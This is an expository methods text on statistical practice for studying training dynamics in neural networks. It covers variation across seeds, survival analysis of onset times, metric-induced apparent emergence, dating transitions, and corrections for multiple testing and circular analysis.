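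Using one prompt per task probably exaggerates the variation between seeds. The same model often learned different examples of a task at different times, so some of the variation may be specific to the chosen prompt. The success rate also depends on the prompts. All ten of the 410M runs solved the counting prompt, but only seven copied correctly on every example in a further test.

Sometimes a run fails altogether. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026), five of nine seeds with identical settings produced usable language models. The 95% interval for the success rate is 21% to 86%. The four failures also differed from one another, so runs that fail the same test may have little else in common. In one failed run, the activity in the early layers collapsed to almost a single dimension, while in another it spread over far more dimensions than usual.

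### Why averages are steadier than single skills

These results are consistent because an average can vary much less between runs than the single skills it covers. Suppose a benchmark covers 100 skills, and each run has an independent 50% chance of acquiring each one. If a run scores 100 for a skill it has and 0 for one it lacks, the standard deviation between runs is 50 points for any single skill but only 5 points for the average of all 100, because lucky and unlucky outcomes mostly cancel. The loss averages over far more than 100 skills, so it can be almost identical across runs that have learned different things.

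The cancellation fails when one cause affects many skills at once. If the outcomes for each pair of skills have a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the average rises from 5 to 16.5 points. The loss spikes in the two 410M Pythia runs probably affected many skills at once, which would explain why those runs stood out even in average accuracy.

Real benchmarks show the same contrast. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether a 3-billion-parameter language model benefits from brief training on artificial sequences of brackets before training on ordinary text. Across three seeds, the average gain over a range of tests was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. On BLiMP, the test of grammatical judgement that Chen and colleagues used, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9. A single run would have been enough to find the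 average gain, but it could have shown either a gain or a loss on BLiMP.

A single skill can also be highly repeatable if it is easy enough. The variance between runs is largest when a skill's success rate is 50% and is zero at 0% and 100%. In Ootani's grokking experiments, 4 of 10 runs learned a certain calculation modulo 10 with 2,000 training examples, and all 10 learned it with 3,000. All 10 runs learned the same calculation modulo 8 with either amount of data. One run would have been representative in three of these four conditions, but the researcher couldn't have known which three without repeating the runs.

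This also explains most of the apparent conflict over timing in Pythia. Attention to the previous token helps with nearly all text, and many heads could supply it, so it appears early and at similar steps. Copying a long sequence of numbers on one prompt is a narrower skill. In Baherwani and colleagues' tests, even the smaller models learned simple in-context repetition, the task closest to what induction heads do, rather early.

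A high success rate doesn't guarantee consistent timing. In one of Ootani's settings, all ten runs succeeded, but the transition came anywhere between about 320 and 760 epochs. Any one of these runs would show that the model can learn the task, but its transition might come in less than half as many epochs as another run's.

How much runs vary across seeds depends on the training method as well as the difficulty of the skill. Hu and colleagues repeated Nanda and colleagues' modular addition experiment with 40 seeds. Some runs generalized thousands of epochs before others, and they took several routes through the hidden states. Forty image classifiers trained on a standard image dataset all followed the same route, but runs began to differ when Hu and colleagues removed two features that stabilize training. Stabilizing the training of the addition model made it less sensitive to the seed and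 greatly shortened the delay before it generalized. The variation therefore came from the set-up, not from addition itself, so an estimate of between-run variation may not carry over to another set-up, even for the same task.

### Why a mean and standard deviation mislead

Suppose ten runs form two clusters, with six scoring 90 and four scoring 10. The mean is 58 and the standard deviation is 41. No run scores within 30 points of the mean, so a reader who took 58 as a typical score would be misled. A bell curve with this mean and standard deviation would also put nearly a quarter of the scores outside the possible range of 0 to 100.

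The mean also mixes the chance of success with the quality of the successful runs. If a new training method raises the number of successes from six to eight, the mean rises from 58 to 74, although the successful runs are no better than before. The mean can also fall while the successful runs improve. On Zhao and colleagues' counting task, widening the model lowered the mean accuracy over part of the range because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept getting more accurate.

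With few runs, the split may not be visible. If 60% of runs succeed, three runs will all land in the same cluster 28% of the time, and five runs will 9% of the time. The standard deviation is then close to zero, and the confidence interval is misleadingly narrow. Assuming a normal distribution does the most harm in this case, because the researcher can't tell from the data that the assumption is wrong.

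When a small sample includes both clusters, its standard deviation mainly reflects how the runs happened to divide between them. *Below the Noise Floor* (2026), a study of training small models to imitate larger ones, found a standard deviation of 48.7 for one method from only three runs. It advises readers to treat the figure as a sign of high variance, not a precise estimate. Its other conditions had at most six runs, which was enough to show that some runs collapse but not how often.

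### What to report instead

The basic remedy is to show every run. Ten points on a plot take little space and make two clusters easy to see. The most useful number to add is the success rate, with its interval and the criterion for success, followed by the scores of the successful runs alone. In the example above, "6 of 10 runs succeeded, and each of those scored 90" leaves out nothing important. The interval matters because a success rate from ten runs is rough. Ootani treats differences of less than about 30 percentage points between two such rates as noise.

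Researchers can check for more than one cluster with Hartigan's dip test. The test compares the cumulative curve of the observed results, which gives the share of results at or below each value, with that of the closest single-peaked distribution. The largest gap between the two curves is called the dip. The p-value is the probability of a dip at least this large if the results came from a single-peaked distribution, usually taken to be flat. In Zhao and colleagues' 80 Qwen2.5 runs with 10% MMLU data, the p-value for the loss was below 0.001.

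The dip test is much less informative with few runs. Sahu and Pandey trained their website-operating model ten times on its hardest task and judged that the results formed two clusters, but the test gave a p-value of 0.07. They were still right to reject the mean and standard deviation as a summary, because a non-significant result from ten runs is not evidence of a single cluster. The test can also miss a small cluster, such as one failure in twenty runs, which may be the cluster a safety researcher cares about most.

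Onset times need different treatment, because a run that never reaches the criterion has no onset to average. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) leaves such runs out of its average delay and reports how many there were. This is transparent, but the average can still mislead. Suppose six of ten runs of design A reach the criterion at 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 thousand steps, and the other four have not reached it when training ends at 100 thousand. Design B has the same six onsets, and its other four runs reach the criterion at 80, 85, 90 and 95 thousand. The average onset is then 45 thousand steps for A and 62 thousand for B, but A looks faster only because the average leaves out its four slowest runs.

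Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event, offers a better method. *Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2017) describes an observation as censored when the study ends, or loses track of the subject, before the event has happened, so the event time is known only to be later than the last observation. In the example, A's four failures have onsets later than 100 thousand steps. The median onset is then 65 thousand steps for both designs, since the fifth and sixth fastest runs have the same onsets in each.

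Another summary is the restricted mean, the average time spent without the behaviour up to a fixed limit. With a limit of 100 thousand steps, each failure counts as 100 thousand. The restricted mean is 67 thousand steps for A and 62 thousand for B, so B correctly ranks ahead. The researcher should state the limit and must use the same one for both designs, because a longer limit would give the failures more weight.

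The Kaplan–Meier estimator is the standard tool when runs stop at different times. *Too much information* (2022) uses it for programs that solve logic problems, because waiting for every program to finish would have taken too long. For training runs, let d be the number of runs that reach onset at a given step, and let n be the number that, just before that step, are still training and have not shown the behaviour. The estimated share of runs without the behaviour is the product of (1 − d/n) over all the onset steps so far.

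Suppose five runs are due to last 100 thousand steps. Three reach onset, at 20, 40 and 60 thousand steps. One stops at 30 thousand because of a hardware fault, and one finishes without the behaviour. Five runs are at risk at the first onset, three at the second and two at the third, so the estimate is

(4/5) × (2/3) × (1/2) = 0.27.

The estimated success rate by the end of training is 73%. The estimator uses the fact that the interrupted run had no onset in its first 30,000 steps. Counting that run as a failure would give 60%, and leaving it out would give 75%.

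Treating a stopped run as censored works only if the reason for stopping is unrelated to when the behaviour would have appeared. A hardware fault usually meets that condition. Abandoning a run after a loss spike probably doesn't, because a damaged run may be less likely to learn the behaviour, and treating it as censored would make the success rate look too high. Censoring also leaves open whether a failed run needed more time or would never have succeeded, so papers should report the length of training alongside the success rate.

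These methods don't reduce the number of runs needed. *Sampling and Curvature in First-Exit Comparisons for Momentum SGD* (2026) applies restricted means to the time training takes to leave a region of weight space, with three or four seeds in most comparisons. Resampling three seeds can produce only ten different combinations, so a bootstrap interval is based on very few distinct values.

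## Choosing a metric and dating a transition

Survival methods take each run's onset time as given, so a researcher first has to choose a metric and a rule for dating the transition from its curve. Either choice can make a gradual change look sudden, or the reverse. Adding seeds doesn't correct this, because every run is measured with the same metric and dated by the same rule.

### How a metric creates a jump

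Suppose a correct answer consists of ten tokens, and exact-match scoring gives credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.80 to 0.95, exact-match accuracy rises from 0.11 to 0.60. Earlier in training, when p rises from 0.30 to 0.50, exact-match accuracy only reaches 0.001. On a test of 200 prompts, the model would then have an 82% chance of getting every prompt wrong, so the curve would look flat at zero even though the model had improved.

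Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many "emergent abilities", skills that seem to appear suddenly as models get larger, arise in this way. They compare models of different sizes rather than checkpoints of one run, but the same calculation applies. Their best evidence comes from scoring the same outputs with two metrics. On two arithmetic tasks with four- or five-digit answers, the accuracy of GPT-3 models jumped at the larger sizes, while the number of wrong tokens fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest models had above-chance accuracy.

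Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. More than 92% of the abilities that an earlier list had labelled emergent appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. The second gives full credit if the model rates the right option highest and none otherwise. The 92% figure is harder to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench tasks use these metrics, because common metrics will account for many abilities of any kind.

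A jump under exact match is still real for anyone who needs the whole answer. If a dangerous procedure has ten steps and fails unless all ten are right, exact match is the relevant measure of danger, though per-step accuracy would give earlier warning. But the jump doesn't show that anything inside the model changed abruptly.

Some transitions still appear under a different metric, and Schaeffer and colleagues don't deny that genuine ones may exist. Chen and colleagues replaced their accuracy scores for BERT with continuous ones, such as the relative probability of the grammatical sentence in each pair, and the transitions remained clear. Zhao and colleagues still found two clusters of runs when they measured loss.

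Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, reply directly to Schaeffer and colleagues. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested checkpoints on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam. Accuracy and the probability of the correct option both stayed at the level of guessing until the training loss fell to about 2.2. Performance then climbed gradually, so the result is evidence of a late start more than of a jump, though a late start is enough to make extrapolation fail.

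### How an average hides a jump

The opposite error is to take a smooth loss curve as evidence of smooth learning. If a model acquires 100 skills abruptly, at evenly spaced times, and each lowers the average loss by the same small amount, the loss will look like it is declining steadily. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces a method called POLCA to find such changes. It first identifies the directions in weight space along which the loss has the highest curvature. For each test token, it then estimates how much of the change in loss came from the model's movement along each direction. Finally, it groups tokens for which these estimates follow similar curves over training.

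One test of POLCA used a small transformer that learns to add three-digit numbers, where the skills are known in advance. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but missed carrying a 1. In the purest group, only 51% of tokens involved a carry, compared with 97% for POLCA. POLCA forms separate groups for every direction, which gives it more chances to produce a pure one, but an older method that splits the loss along single weights reached only 79%. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, POLCA found groups that matched grammatical constructions, some of which improved suddenly while their ordinary loss stayed smooth.

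Averaging over runs hides jumps in the same way. Suppose ten runs each jump from a score of 0% to 100% in a single step, the first at step 1,000, the second at step 2,000 and so on. The mean rises by 10 points every 1,000 steps and is 50% at step 5,000, even though every run scores either 0% or 100% throughout.

Psychologists have long known of this problem in human learning curves. In *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, Smith and Ell (2015) simulated 50 learners who each jumped from near-chance to near-perfect accuracy at a different time, and the average curve was gradual. They recommend aligning learners at the point where each reaches a criterion before averaging. When real people who had to discover a rule for sorting images were aligned this way, their accuracy rose by about 40 percentage points between two successive blocks of six trials.

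Alignment can also exaggerate a jump. Scores just before the criterion tend to be low because a high score might have counted as reaching it, and scores just after tend to be high for the same reason. Smith and Ell simulated learners with known abilities and found that this bias was negligible for jumps as large as those in their data. Researchers would have to repeat that check for a smaller or noisier transition, and they should plot the separate runs for any transition.

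### Dating the onset

The simplest criterion is a threshold, such as 50% accuracy, but a noisy score can cross it by luck. Suppose a model's true accuracy stays at 40%, and a researcher tests it on 100 fresh prompts at each of 50 checkpoints. The chance that it scores 50% or higher at least once is about 75%. Requiring two such scores in a row reduces this to under 4%.

A model can also lose an ability after acquiring it. Some runs in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) fell back below 95% test accuracy long after grokking. The study therefore dates the transition by the first crossing of 95%, since counting every checkpoint below that level as pre-transition would have included some from long afterwards.

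Chen and colleagues avoid a threshold by looking for the sharpest bend in the curve. For a score f and a chosen distance Δ, the onset is the step t that maximises

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)].

On an S-shaped curve with a small Δ, this point comes 21% of the way up. For a falling loss, the researcher has to reverse the sign, or the formula will find the end of the drop. The formula also returns a date for any curve, including one with no transition. Kangaslahti and colleagues use it to count hidden breakthroughs, and report finding them in 35.5% of POLCA's groups. This means the sharpest bend in those groups came, on average, after step 1,000, when the overall loss had levelled off. The figure doesn't measure how sharp the bends were.

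Checkpoint spacing matters as much as the criterion. In an invented example, the scores of two runs follow S-shaped curves of the same steepness. Run A reaches 50% at step 5,000 and run B at step 4,400, so B is 600 steps ahead at every threshold. The table gives the first checkpoint at which each run meets the threshold.

| Threshold | True onset, A and B | Checkpoints every 1,000 steps | Checkpoints at 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 |
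|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4,121 and 3,521 | 5,000 and 4,000 | 8,000 and 4,000 |
| 50% | 5,000 and 4,400 | 5,000 and 5,000 | 8,000 and 8,000 |
| 90% | 5,879 and 5,279 | 6,000 and 6,000 | 8,000 and 8,000 |

With doubling checkpoints and a 10% threshold, A seems to take twice as long as B, but the difference disappears at a 50% threshold. It is more accurate to report each onset as an interval, from the last checkpoint below the threshold to the first one that meets it. At the 10% threshold, A's interval is 4,000 to 8,000 and B's is 2,000 to 4,000, so the gap could be small.

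The same shift occurs in real data. *How many ontogenetic points are needed to accurately describe the ontogeny* reports a change in the growth of nautilus shells that probably marks hatching. The change appears at a shell diameter of 25.2 mm when measurements are closely spaced and at about 20 mm when they are sparse. Chen and colleagues found that the public checkpoints of the MultiBERTs were too far apart to date the spike in attention structure at all.

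Smoothing also shifts the estimated date of a transition. Suppose a score jumps from 0 to 1 at step 5,000, with a checkpoint every 100 steps, and a researcher replaces each score with the average of the 11 scores centred on it. The smoothed curve passes 10% at step 4,600, which is 400 steps before the jump, and the jump becomes a slope 1,000 steps long. Smoothing across a known interruption is particularly misleading. In *Improving Accuracy and Temporal Resolution of Learning Curve Estimation*, a moving average that ran across the breaks between sessions produced a smooth curve for 20 learners and masked the effects of the breaks. In a training run, a restart or a sudden change in the learning rate is a similar interruption.

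The choice of time axis can also make a steady rise look abrupt. A score that rises at a constant rate over 100,000 steps looks flat and then seems to shoot up on a logarithmic axis, because 90% of the rise falls in the last tenfold increase in steps. If the score instead rises by the same amount with each doubling of steps, it seems to leap at the start on a linear axis, where 60% of the rise falls in the first 1% of training. A transition that looks abrupt on only one of the two axes needs more evidence.

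A transition can be plotted against quantities other than training time, such as the loss. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), larger models acquired an ability to recall earlier sequences after fewer training examples, but models of all sizes acquired it at about the same loss. Plotting against loss can therefore reveal a regularity that plotting against training steps obscures. It can also create a jump, because a long plateau in the loss shrinks to a single point and any gradual change during it becomes a vertical line. Chen and colleagues plotted their transitions against the size of the weights and the distance the weights had travelled, and the transitions remained abrupt.

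### Testing for a change point

Change-point methods estimate when a series begins to behave differently. Many of them fit one flat level before the change and another after it, which is a poor test of abruptness. If a score climbs in a straight line, such a method will split it in the middle and remove 75% of the squared error left by a single flat level. This reduction looks like strong evidence for a change only because the fit was compared with a model of no change.

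*The Ignition Index* (2026) applies a change-point algorithm to a measure of how sharply a model's internal representations respond to a signal. Across 19 checkpoints of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the algorithm found a change at step 256, with the measure's average rising from 39.6 to 66.0. Ten of those checkpoints come from the first 256 of 143,000 training steps. The algorithm also required at least three checkpoints in each segment, so it couldn't have placed a change after step 32,000, which excludes the last 78% of training. The measure may well have risen early, but this analysis can't establish that the early rise was the main change in training.

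A better test compares the change-point model with a smooth curve. Ganger and Brent (2004), in *Reexamining the Vocabulary Spurt*, used this approach to look for the sudden acceleration in word learning that many psychologists expected in a child's second year. They fitted two curves to each of 38 children's learning rates: an S-shaped curve, which has an inflection point, and a quadratic, which has none. The S-shaped curve fitted better for only five children.

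A researcher could fit both kinds of curve to each training run, penalise the one with more free parameters, and report how many runs favour each. If the researcher searched for the best date to split the curve, the standard p-value will be too small, because it is valid only for a date chosen in advance. Neighbouring checkpoints also tend to deviate from the curve in the same direction, so software that assumes independent errors will find too many changes.

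Even when a change is real, its estimated date can be consistently wrong. *Using cluster‐based permutation tests to estimate MEG/EEG onsets* (Rousselet, 2024) simulated brain recordings with a signal that began at 160 milliseconds. Six methods typically dated it 22 to 44 milliseconds late because the signal started weakly. A change-point algorithm had the smallest average error, about 25 milliseconds. Taking the median over 20 simulated participants made its estimates vary much less, but they were still 24 milliseconds late. More training runs would also give a more precise onset without removing the delay. The delay matters less when comparing two designs whose curves have similar shapes and noise, because the delays largely cancel.

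Rousselet also objects to the common practice of calling the first statistically significant time point the onset. A non-significant result before that point doesn't show that the effect was absent. To estimate the uncertainty in the onset, he resamples participants and then trials within each participant, and recalculates the onset each time. The equivalent for a training study is to resample runs and then prompts.

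Change-point methods have done poorly as live alarms. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (2026) tested three of them on training runs in which a model's representations were known to deteriorate. The best combinations of method and signal, picked after the fact, raised an alarm within ten epochs of the onset in only 9 of 26 cases. They also raised alarms in some runs with no decline.

### Two changes at the same time

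Many things change early in training, so two curves that bend together are weak evidence that one change caused the other, though researchers often infer this. In the Pythia runs, benchmark accuracy, probe accuracy and attention to the previous token all began to rise near step 1,000. Suppose 60% of all measurable changes fall between the same two checkpoints, and the next three intervals contain 20%, 10% and 10%. Two unrelated changes will then fall in the same interval 42% of the time.

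The order of two changes is also weak evidence, because it can depend on the metric. If an internal structure and per-token accuracy grow in lockstep from 0 to 1, the structure reaches half its final strength when per-token accuracy is 50%, but exact-match accuracy on ten tokens doesn't reach 50% until per-token accuracy is about 93%. A researcher who plots the structure alongside exact match will see the structure form well before the ability, even though the two developed together.

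The test is stronger when onsets vary between runs. If the structure forms early in some runs and late in others, and the ability follows each time, a fixed training schedule can't explain the match. But the match could still arise because some runs learn everything faster, so intervening on the structure is a better test still. Chen and colleagues did this in BERT, though they acknowledge that their intervention may have acted on something closely related to the attention structure instead.

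### What to fix and what to vary

Researchers can make most of these choices on pilot runs and then commit to them before looking at the confirmatory runs, which they use only to test the claim.

| Choice | What to fix in advance | Sensitivity check to report |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | One main metric that suits the claim | The same outputs under a continuous metric, and separate skills |
| Criterion | The threshold and the number of checkpoints in a row | Onsets at a lower and a higher threshold |
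| Checkpoints | The schedule, with most where the pilot runs changed | Onsets without every second checkpoint |
| Smoothing | The window, or none | Onsets from the raw scores |
| Time axis | Steps, tokens or loss, and the scale | Plots on linear and logarithmic axes |
| Shape | The smooth curve that a change-point model has to beat | The number of runs that favour each model |

*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* shows how to get closely spaced measurements without storing thousands of models. The researchers set the rule for choosing checkpoints before the confirmatory runs began. They first measured each run every 100 steps without saving the model. They then trained it again from the same seed, saved it only at the chosen steps, and confirmed that its weights matched those of the first pass. This doubles the computation needed for training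 and works only if the computation is exactly repeatable.

Repeating an analysis with fewer checkpoints takes little extra work and can show how much the result depends on their spacing. *Mode Dynamics* (2026) extracts the main patterns of change from a series of checkpoints. The five leading patterns at a spacing of 100 steps had an overlap of 0.85 with those at 200 steps, 0.74 with those at 500 and 0.53 with those at 1,000, where 1 means identical. *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training Time Predictor of Test Accuracy* (2026) counts a transition whenever any layer's separation of the classes changes by more than 5% of its starting value within an epoch. It acknowledges that it didn't try a full range of thresholds, so its counts may depend heavily on the 5%.

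A claim can pass these checks even if the date does not. In the two-run example, B never comes after A under any combination of threshold and spacing, so the checks at least don't contradict a claim that B comes first. But the measured gap ranges from zero to 4,000 steps, and if a paper reported only one of those figures, that figure would mostly reflect the checkpoint schedule.

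## Testing many components and checkpoints at once

A researcher who has fixed the metric and the threshold can still search for a component and checkpoint that show an effect. The Pythia model with 160 million parameters has 144 attention heads and 154 checkpoints. Comparing each head's score between models trained under two conditions, at every checkpoint, requires 22,176 tests. If the conditions made no difference to any head, about 1,100 of the tests would give a p-value below 0.05.

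### False findings that look like phases

These 1,100 false findings would cluster in neighbouring checkpoints, because a head whose score is high by chance at one checkpoint will probably be high at the next. If the chance deviations at neighbouring checkpoints have a correlation of 0.99, the expected number of false findings stays the same, but they form about 150 stretches, roughly one per head, averaging seven checkpoints each. On a plot, each stretch looks like a phase in which the condition affects the head. Several significant checkpoints in a row are therefore weak evidence of a real effect.

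The same correlation between checkpoints makes it hard to test which of two curves moved first. Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, followed 45 checkpoints from one training run of OLMo-2, a public language model. The number of retrieval heads, which copy a needed fact from earlier in a long text, stayed near 100 for about 2 trillion tokens and then rose about 3.5-fold. The average size of the heads' query weights fell as the count rose, with a correlation of −0.75. Bayram did not test which change came first, because shuffling such strongly correlated checkpoints would have made the p-values too small.

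Heads in the same layer are not independent either. In Llama-2, another public model, the retrieval heads had larger query weights than the rest, and a t-test that treated all 1,024 heads as independent gave a p-value of 0.000007. Bayram then shuffled the "retrieval" label among the heads within each layer, keeping the number of retrieval heads in each layer the same. The p-value rose to 0.43, which suggests that the original difference was mostly between layers.

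### Three correction procedures

A researcher can limit either of two error rates. The familywise error rate is the probability of at least one false finding among all the tests. The false discovery rate is the expected share of declared findings that are false.

The Bonferroni correction limits the familywise error rate by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 22,176 tests, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.0000023. Holm's procedure limits the same rate but is less strict. With m tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

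The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest of m p-values is at most 0.05 × k/m, then counts the results with the k smallest p-values as significant. The table shows the results of applying all three procedures to five p-values.

| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
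| 0.001 | 0.010, keep | 0.010, keep | 0.010, keep |
| 0.008 | 0.010, keep | 0.0125, keep | 0.020, keep |
| 0.020 | 0.010, reject | 0.0167, reject and stop | 0.030, keep |
| 0.035 | 0.010, reject | not reached | 0.040, keep |
| 0.20 | 0.010, reject | not reached | 0.050, reject |

Bonferroni and Holm keep two results, and Benjamini–Hochberg keeps four. If the third p-value had been 0.015, Holm would have kept it too. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search for candidates, where a few false positives do little harm, but a claim that depends on one particular head needs familywise control.

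Many papers adjust the p-values and leave the threshold at 0.05. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) compares how well different language models' internal activity matches brain recordings. On one benchmark, models trained on children's stories beat models with random weights, with a p-value of 0.018. This was the fifth smallest of twelve p-values, so Holm's procedure multiplies it by 8, and a small further adjustment to keep the p-values in order brings it to 0.145. After correction, no comparison with random weights was significant, but two comparisons between models trained on stories and models trained on computer code were, with adjusted p-values below 0.001.

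Bonferroni and Holm are valid under any dependence between tests, but they are stricter than necessary when many tests are positively correlated. Benjamini–Hochberg requires tests that are independent or positively related in a certain way. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version drops this requirement by dividing every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. For 22,176 tests, this divisor is about 10.6. In the example with five p-values, Benjamini–Yekutieli would keep only two.

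### Which tests to count

A correction also depends on which tests the researcher includes in the family, the set corrected together. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) registered a small family of primary tests, but its analysis code left out the correction. An earlier revision of the paper then applied Holm to a different family of sixteen tests. Correcting over the registered family instead changed none of the conclusions. If the results had been closer to the significance threshold, a researcher who chose the family after seeing the p-values could have picked one in which the favoured result survived.

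In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) further trained OLMo-2 checkpoints with random rewards to see what each could still learn. They applied the Holm correction within each of seven families of tests, and again across all 290 tests. They chose these analyses after inspecting the results, and they acknowledge that the correction does not cover every hypothesis and protocol they had considered earlier.

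Running fewer tests often helps. When comparing two phases of the original training, Mao and colleagues averaged over the checkpoints in each phase, so each seed contributed one number per phase. Ha, Anik and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training*, ran one test per head. They measured how strongly each head in a video-generating model concentrated its attention on a few frames, then tested whether a line with a bend fitted the head's curve across checkpoints better than a straight line. For a model with 588 heads and 60 checkpoints, this replaced 35,280 possible tests with 588.

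Even so, Benjamini–Hochberg alone kept between 50% and 84% of the heads in the four main runs. The p-values were probably too small, because the simulated noise behind them treated the checkpoints as evenly spaced, although the gaps between them grew during training. Correcting for the number of tests cannot fix inaccurate p-values. Ha and colleagues also required a head's concentration score, which ranges from 0 to 1, to rise by more than 0.1. This left 16 to 75 heads per run, a small number that they attribute to this requirement and not to the correction.

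### A permutation test on the largest statistic

A permutation test can account for the dependence between heads and checkpoints without a formula for it. The researcher calculates the difference between conditions for every head at every checkpoint, divides each difference by its standard error, and records the largest result. The researcher then shuffles the condition labels among whole runs, recalculates all 22,176 statistics, and records the largest again, repeating this for every possible labelling. The corrected p-value for a head at a checkpoint is the share of labellings, including the true one, whose largest statistic is at least as big as the one observed for that head and checkpoint. Shuffling whole runs preserves the correlations between heads and checkpoints within each run.

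The same method can test the length of a run of significant checkpoints. Neighbouring checkpoints tend to deviate together, as do neighbouring points in a brain scan. In a simulation for *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) recorded the largest cluster of active points in each of 1,000 scans with no real effect, then set a cluster-size threshold that noise alone would exceed in only 5% of scans. A researcher studying training could record the longest run of significant checkpoints in each shuffle and set a threshold for run length in the same way.

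With three runs per condition, the smallest two-sided p-value this test can give is 0.10, so it cannot reach 0.05 however large the effect. A one-sided test can reach exactly 0.05, but only if the true labelling gives the largest statistic of all 20 labellings. That is hard with so few runs, because some heads will by chance have nearly identical scores within each condition, which makes their t-statistics very large. Among 22,176 independent t-statistics with no real effect, the largest is typically about 21 with three runs per condition, compared with about 4.2 with many runs.

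A t-test can still give smaller p-values, because it assumes normally distributed scores. *RealGuard* (2026) reports three runs at each of three sizes of a model that screens for harmful content. T-tests against an earlier model gave p-values of 0.012 after Holm's correction, whereas a permutation test that reverses the signs of three differences could not have given a p-value below 0.25. The t-tests also treat the earlier model's score as fixed, although it also came from a training run. Even so, the new model beat the earlier one in all nine runs, so the improvement may well be real.

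### Choosing and testing on the same data

A correction limits how many false findings a search produces, but the largest measured effects will still tend to be overestimates. Suppose that removing any one of 144 heads lowers a model's accuracy by exactly 2 points, and that each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The largest measured drop will be about 4.6 points, but measuring that head again will give 2 points on average.

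Extreme first results often shrink in this way. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), removing a random set of heads as a control raised a billion-parameter Pythia model's score on an induction test from 4% to 36%. Scores after removing each of eight other random sets averaged 8%, and none exceeded 28%. The researchers looked for a mechanism behind the first result but found no consistent one.

Selecting the best run also inflates results, and the inflation grows with the number of runs. The best of four runs is about 1.0 standard deviations above the average, and the best of eight about 1.4. Mao and colleagues plot the best run for each kind of reward, with four seeds for correct rewards and eight for random ones in their main task. They state that this maximum depends on the number of seeds and doesn't estimate typical performance.

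Using the same data to choose what to test and then to test it is called circular analysis, or double dipping. Kriegeskorte and colleagues demonstrated the problem with brain scans. They selected points that responded differently between conditions, then tested whether activity at those points revealed which task a person was doing. Accuracy was above 90%, where guessing would give 50%. The same analysis of random numbers gave equivalent results, because the selection had used the data reserved for the test. When they selected points without those data, accuracy on the task fell to chance, so the original result was an artifact of the selection. Accuracy on the kind of object a person was viewing fell to about 75%, which was still significant, so that effect was real but the circular analysis had exaggerated it.

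Correcting for multiple tests during selection does not alone prevent bias in later tests on the same data. In a second simulation, a brain region responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to D. Kriegeskorte and colleagues located the region by comparing A with D, with a proper correction, and then used the same data to compare A with B. The second comparison was significant in 20 of 100 simulations, instead of the expected 5 or so. Points where noise had raised the response to A were more likely to enter the selected region, which biased the average in favour of A.

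"Circular analysis in systems neuroscience: the dangers of double dipping" found at least one circular analysis in 57 of 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008. It did not conclude that these papers' main claims were wrong, since a claim might not depend on the distorted result, or the distortion might be small.

Picking the checkpoints where two conditions differ most and then testing the difference there is the same mistake as one described in *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings*, where researchers chose the time windows for their analysis after inspecting the curves. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes researchers who split neurons into groups by their initial activity and then found that the quiet ones became more active. Attention heads grouped by their score at an early checkpoint would show the same pattern even if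 nothing had changed, because some of the low scores were low only by chance.

### Searching in some runs and testing in others

The remedy is to use different data for the search and the test. For a claim about how a type of model develops, the two sets of data must come from different runs. The researcher can search the exploratory runs freely, then write down one prediction, including the measure, the threshold and the direction, and test it in separate confirmatory runs. Because the confirmatory runs test only one prediction, the result needs no correction for the thousands of tests in the search.

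Testing one prediction in new runs also takes fewer runs than testing everything at once. The rule of 16 s²/d² runs per condition is based on a threshold of 1.96 standard errors. A Bonferroni correction for 22,176 tests raises the threshold to 4.73 standard errors and the requirement to 62 s²/d² runs per condition. Testing one prediction therefore takes about a quarter as many runs, plus the few used for the search.

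In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained small language models that learned to continue "Sue cried because" with "she" and later lost the ability. One model was right 94% of the time by step 925 and almost never by step 3,500. They ran three exploratory seeds in each setting, accepted a claim about a setting only if at least two showed the predicted behaviour, and did not allow themselves to add seeds after reading a result. They also trained 18 further runs with new seeds, which they left unexamined and reserved for two registered predictions. These runs took about 8 of the project's 36 GPU-hours of training.

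Of the 42 predictions registered and scored, 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 could not be judged because a measurement or intervention failed its validity check. Publishing the failures makes the successes more credible. The two-out-of-three rule is weaker than it sounds, because a behaviour that appears in half of all runs would pass half the time. One that appears in 10% of runs would pass only 3% of the time. Two successes in three runs are compatible with a success rate as low as 14%.

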